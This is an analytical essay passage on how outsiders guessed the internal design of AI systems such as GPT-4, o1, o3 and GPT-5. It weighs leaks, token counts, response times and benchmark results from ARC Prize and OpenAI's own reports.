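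The causes in the table also come from the companies, and outsiders can confirm only parts of them. For example, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models, but in June its system card described a plan to do so for a narrow class of requests. The April statement was about complaints of falling quality and the June plan was a safety measure, so Anthropic may not have seen any conflict. But an operator who had taken the April statement as a lasting promise would have underestimated the chance of a deliberate change in June.

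## Guesses about the design of GPT-4, o3 and later systems

People who guess at the design of a new system work from its behaviour, its price and whatever insiders let slip. Unlike people who suspect a downgrade, they can't compare the system with its own past.

### GPT-4 and the eight experts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or structure. On 20 June George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that it was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion weights each. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Soumith Chintala of Meta repeated the claim that day, and Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's AI work on Bing, had hinted at it the day before. None of them worked at OpenAI, but Parakhin was in a position to know because Bing ran on GPT-4.

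The newsletter described GPT-4 as eight smaller models put together. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, that description is misleading, because the experts are blocks inside one network.

Three weeks later Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, gave an engineering argument for the same conclusion. The time a server takes to read the weights in use limits its speed, and a chat service has to write at least as fast as people read, which they put at about 8 tokens per second. They calculated that even eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a trillion-weight dense network (one that uses all its weights for every token) fast enough for the quickest readers. GPT-4 kept up with human readers on older A100 chips, at $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, so they concluded that it used only some of its weights for each token.

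Here is a rough version of the calculation with Hotz's figures. Suppose groups of eight A100s each hold some of the layers and take turns, so that eight chips are working on a token at any moment. Together they can read about 16,000 gigabytes per second. At two bytes each, 1,760 billion weights take up 3,520 gigabytes, so a dense network could write no more than

16,000 / 3,520 = 4.5 tokens per second

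which is slower than people read. If each token used only two of the eight experts, the chips would read about a quarter as much, and the limit would be 18.

But a dense network with 440 billion weights would also reach 18. Speed limits how many weights can be active, and showing that others are idle requires a separate estimate of the total. Patel and Wong had a total, "larger than 1 trillion", but they had gathered their information from what they called many sources. Without that total, the speed and price would have fitted a smaller dense network just as well.

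Other people based their guesses on GPT-4's behaviour, in particular its varying answers at a temperature of zero. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set* set out two theories. In the first, GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, and tokens from different customers share each expert's limited capacity. Suppose each expert accepts at most 100 tokens from a batch. If 101 tokens are routed to the same expert, one of them has to go to another expert or skip that step, and which one depends on what other customers have sent. In the second theory, rounding errors cause the variation.

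The first mechanism does occur in some mixtures of experts, but dense networks' answers vary too. Before GPT-4 came out, a user had already offered the rounding explanation in another thread, *A question on determinism*. Thinking Machines Lab's test later showed that a mixture of experts can also give perfectly repeatable answers. Varying answers are therefore about as likely with experts as without them, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. Better evidence would have been variation in GPT-4's answers that rounding could not produce.

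Those who concluded in 2023 from GPT-4's varying answers that it was a mixture of experts were probably right, but mostly by luck. At its March 2024 conference Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, showed performance charts for a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T", where MoE stands for mixture of experts. The 1.8T is close to the 1.76 trillion parameters that eight experts of 220 billion each would have. OpenAI's own open model gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, is also a mixture of experts. Neither fact proves anything about GPT-4, and OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed the claim.

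### Two kinds of search

The next dispute was about o1, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. The model reasons at length before it answers, and many people thought it must be searching through possible lines of reasoning, a claim that could mean two different things.

In the first, a program outside the network runs the search. It has the network generate several possible next steps, scores them with an evaluator, continues from the most promising and drops the rest. Repeating this produces a tree of partial solutions. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses a method of this kind, called Monte Carlo tree search. A much simpler method is for the outside program to request many complete answers and return the most common one.

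In the second, the network writes a single long chain of tokens and does its searching in that text. It might try one method, find a contradiction, go back and try another. No program manages the branches. Training has rewarded chains that reach correct answers, and chains with checking and backtracking reach them more often.

An operator may be unable to tell whether a model made several attempts at a problem in one chain of reasoning or an outside program ran them as separate branches. If a problem takes six attempts of 10,000 tokens each, either design could produce the same answer and a bill for 60,000 reasoning tokens. The seller hides the reasoning itself, as OpenAI did with o1. Response time is a more useful clue than the answer or the bill. At 100 tokens per second, one chain would take ten minutes, while six branches running at once would take under two. But a program can also run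 its branches one after another, which would take about as long as one chain, and a seller can choose to bill only for the branch it kept.

Soon after o1 appeared, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles made of coloured grids, speculated that OpenAI was applying "search or backtracking" to the reasoning tokens. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about the same. It also compared o1 with an entry by Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and then checked them. In both cases, accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the computing power was multiplied by the same factor. The long delay is consistent with search, but equally consistent with a single long chain of reasoning. The accuracy curve is also weak evidence of a tree search,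 because Greenblatt's method produced many complete programs without searching a tree.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, first guessed that o1 checked each reasoning step with a verifier. Three months later, in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued that it did not. OpenAI had published a chart of o1's accuracy rising steadily with the computing power it used to answer, which looked as though someone was adjusting a setting, perhaps the number of branches in a search. Lambert showed how to produce such a chart without any search, by sampling many answers to each question, sorting them by length, and averaging the scores at each length.

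The sorting has to compare answers to the same questions, or it can give the reverse result. When ARC Prize later tested the released o3 on many different puzzles, the model's longer answers were wrong more often, probably because it spent longer on harder puzzles.

### Reading the o3 figures

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize published test results the same day. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, had tested the system at two settings chosen by OpenAI, with 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle. These are the results for 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. The tokens per sample come from dividing the published totals.

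| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 55,800 | about 55,700 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that people could "only speculate" about how o3 worked. He suggested that it searched over possible chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches over moves, guided by an evaluator model. Exploring an enormous number of paths would explain why one puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars.

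In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Lambert took the same test as evidence that o3 wrote 1,024 separate chains and software picked the most common answer, with no tree search. Lambert estimated the cost at about $5,000 per puzzle. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, that would buy about 80 million tokens per answer, far too many for one chain, which is why people were looking for an exotic design. Divided among 1,024 samples, it comes to about 78,000 tokens each, a plausible length for a single chain. The published totals then lowered that figure to about 55,000.

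Lambert's explanation is simpler, and it also accounts for the nearly constant number of tokens per sample. If every sample is an independent chain, total tokens should grow in proportion to the number of samples. A tree search of fixed size inside each sample would produce the same pattern, though, so the figures do not rule that out. The number of tokens per sample also varied more on ARC Prize's 400 public puzzles, averaging about 46,000 with 6 samples and 23,000 with 1,024.

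The times are harder to explain. From the first setting to the second, tokens rose 170-fold but time rose only about 11-fold, which means many of the samples must have run at once. But 55,800 tokens in 1.3 minutes is over 700 tokens per second, which would be extraordinarily fast for one chain from a large model. Perhaps each sample did contain parallel work, or perhaps the system worked on several puzzles at once and the published figure is the total time divided by the number of puzzles. That figure can't support a theory of o3's design unless we know how OpenAI measured it.

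The dollar figures give no information beyond the token counts, because ARC Prize calculated them by multiplying tokens by an assumed price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded a cost of $6,677 for the run with 6 samples on the public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for that run, with the same score and token count, because ARC Prize switched to the price of o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1.

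According to *Summary of SemiAnalysis o1 Reasoning Report* (2024), the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that o1 follows a single chain of reasoning and that o1 pro takes a vote among several. The price of o1 pro, ten times higher per token, is only a small clue, because it would fit either ten chains sold as one or a bigger profit margin. If a seller does charge for hidden chains this way, buyers cannot detect them from the token count on the bill.

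### What OpenAI said about o1 and o3

OpenAI's researchers described the o models as single models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* quotes Nat McAleese as saying they are still "just" large language models, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score. The article compares this to how DeepMind trained its Go program, AlphaGo. The comparison may have added to the confusion, since AlphaGo also ran a tree search while it played.

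In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an openly available reasoning model that learned to check its work and try alternatives in a single chain of reasoning, without tree search. This removed the main reason for thinking that o1 needed tree search, although it can't show what OpenAI built. A blog post about R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), concluded that o1 might never have used tree search.

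The most detailed disclosure came a month later, in OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which describes both kinds of search. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi. Its outside software worked as follows:

1. It split each problem into its scored parts and sampled 10,000 programs for each part.
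2. It ran the programs on test inputs that the model had written, and grouped together those that gave the same outputs.
3. It ranked the groups, using a learned scoring function, the errors on those inputs and the contest's public tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

The system scored 213 points. Picking 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection software added about 57 points.

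OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems without most of this software. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. In its chains of thought, it often wrote a slow but reliable program and compared its outputs with those of a faster one, which is part of what the engineers had previously done outside the model. OpenAI still sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing power.

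"One model" and "search" can therefore both be fair descriptions of the same test. McAleese was describing the network, but something outside it still had to collect 1,024 answers and choose among them. Chollet's evaluator was also plausible, because OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports using one on finished answers. On a mathematics exam, o1 scored 74% with one sample, 83% by majority vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. A function that ranks complete answers is much simpler than one that guides a tree search, but the two would be hard to tell apart from outside.

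A high score doesn't distinguish between them, because outside software can also raise a weaker model's score considerably. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI by sampling, grouping and ranking answers from gpt-oss-120b.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the December test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computing power for each answer. The released model scored 53% at medium effort. ARC Prize thought it did too well for an ordinary single chain of thought and might use a better way of sampling, but called this speculative. OpenAI's accounts make a tree search in o3 unlikely. The best guess is that the system tested in December used a majority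 vote to turn 1,024 samples into one answer, but this is unconfirmed.

### GPT-5's router and its replacement

OpenAI described the structure of GPT-5 when it launched the system in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, so outsiders did not have to guess it. According to the company, the system had a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that selected between them. The selection depended on how difficult the conversation was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for more thought, for example by writing "think hard about this".

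Many users found GPT-5 disappointing on the day it was released. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the next day that the router, which automatically switches between the models, had been broken for part of that day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Hard questions were presumably going to the fast model. No one could have identified this fault from the complaints alone, because a weak new model, a low effort setting and a broken router can all lead to quick, shallow answers to hard questions.

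Because OpenAI had disclosed the router, users could check whether it was responsible for a poor answer. Paying customers could select the reasoning model by hand and ask the same question again, and developers could call that model directly through the API. If the answer improved, the problem was the router's choice of model rather than the reasoning model itself.

A year later OpenAI changed the design. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that Plus and Pro subscribers now get both instant answers and deeper reasoning from the same model, with a slider to set how much it thinks. Free users get a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a button that gives it more time. A quick answer and a slow one could therefore have come from two networks in August 2025 and from one in August 2026.

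OpenAI also tried to remove the difference in style, so that higher effort would feel like the same model taking longer and "not like you're switching to a different model". An operator who inferred the number of networks from tone would probably have been right here, but a company could just as easily train two networks to share a tone.

The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" still covers more than one version, because the update applies only to ordinary chats in ChatGPT, while Codex keeps the earlier version. A user who saw Sol behave differently in the two products would be right to suspect a difference in the model as well as the harness. A second model can also still answer a blocked request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), people in ChatGPT and Codex can retry a prompt on a less capable model when the safeguards get in the way, but they make that choice themselves.

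### Modes that use several agents

Some companies now sell cooperation between agents as a feature. When xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, it said that several agents work on a problem in parallel and then compare their results. GPT-5.6's ultra mode also coordinates several agents. An announcement that a product uses several agents does not show how many networks it uses, because the agents may all be copies of one network, with software dividing the work. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* called Sol Ultra a "model", which may mislead readers into thinking it is a separate network.

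Without the announcements, an operator could have looked for agents by comparing the bill with the clock. If the token count includes every agent's work, then

number of agents working at once ≈ tokens billed / (speed of one agent × delay)

Suppose the ordinary version of a model writes 100 tokens per second, and a response in the special mode takes 150 seconds and is billed as 60,000 tokens. That is 400 tokens per second, as much as four agents would write in parallel. Faster hardware could also explain the rate, so the operator should check whether short, simple answers arrive four times as fast too. If they don't, parallel work is the better explanation, but the operator can't tell from the total whether a team of agents produced it or the system took a vote among separate answers.

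Subscribers usually don't see a token count, so they have to judge from the delay. A coordinator that needs every agent's result has to wait for the slowest. If one agent takes anywhere from one to five minutes, with every time equally likely, it finishes within two minutes on a quarter of tasks. Four such agents would all finish within two minutes on only 0.4% of tasks (0.25⁴). The average wait would rise only from 3 minutes to 4.2, so the lack of quick answers would be a clearer sign of multiple agents than the longer average. A higher effort setting could also remove the quick answers, so the operator would need to know how long one agent takes at that setting.

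A progress display that lists what each agent is doing doesn't establish that a system uses several agents, because the seller designs the display and one model working through a plan could fill in the same list. An operator could learn more from when results arrive. If the results of four long subtasks arrive almost together, after about the time one would take, the subtasks probably ran in parallel.

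### Why some guesses were better

The guess about GPT-4's design relied mainly on a leak. No outsider could have inferred eight experts of 220 billion weights each from the chatbot's answers. Engineering knowledge made the claim believable, because a dense network of the same total size would have been too slow. Chintala's agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, since two people repeating a rumour may have heard it from the same source. Leaks can also be wrong, as developers found out after matching Hunter Alpha to rumours about DeepSeek V4.

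Lambert had no better data on o3 than Chollet, but knew how OpenAI usually tested its models. The company's charts for o1 had shaded bars for a majority vote among 64 samples, so a vote among 1,024 was a small step, whereas a tree search would have been a new design only three months after o1. The model's behaviour was useful mainly for ruling out explanations. The 57 million tokens used on one puzzle could not have been a single chain of thought, but each of the 1,024 samples could have been.

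Official statements helped less than they might have, because people read them in opposite ways. Lambert's first, mistaken guess came from taking OpenAI's publicity at face value, influenced by talk of search in the months before the launch. A reader who commented on the later article also took the publicity at face value, but concluded from its wording and examples that o1 was one model, because OpenAI had called it a model and every chain it published followed a single path.

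The laboratory supplier has no leaked information about its help desk. But Anthropic discloses that its own apps switch from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, which is a better reason to suspect a second model than the flat tone of the answers.
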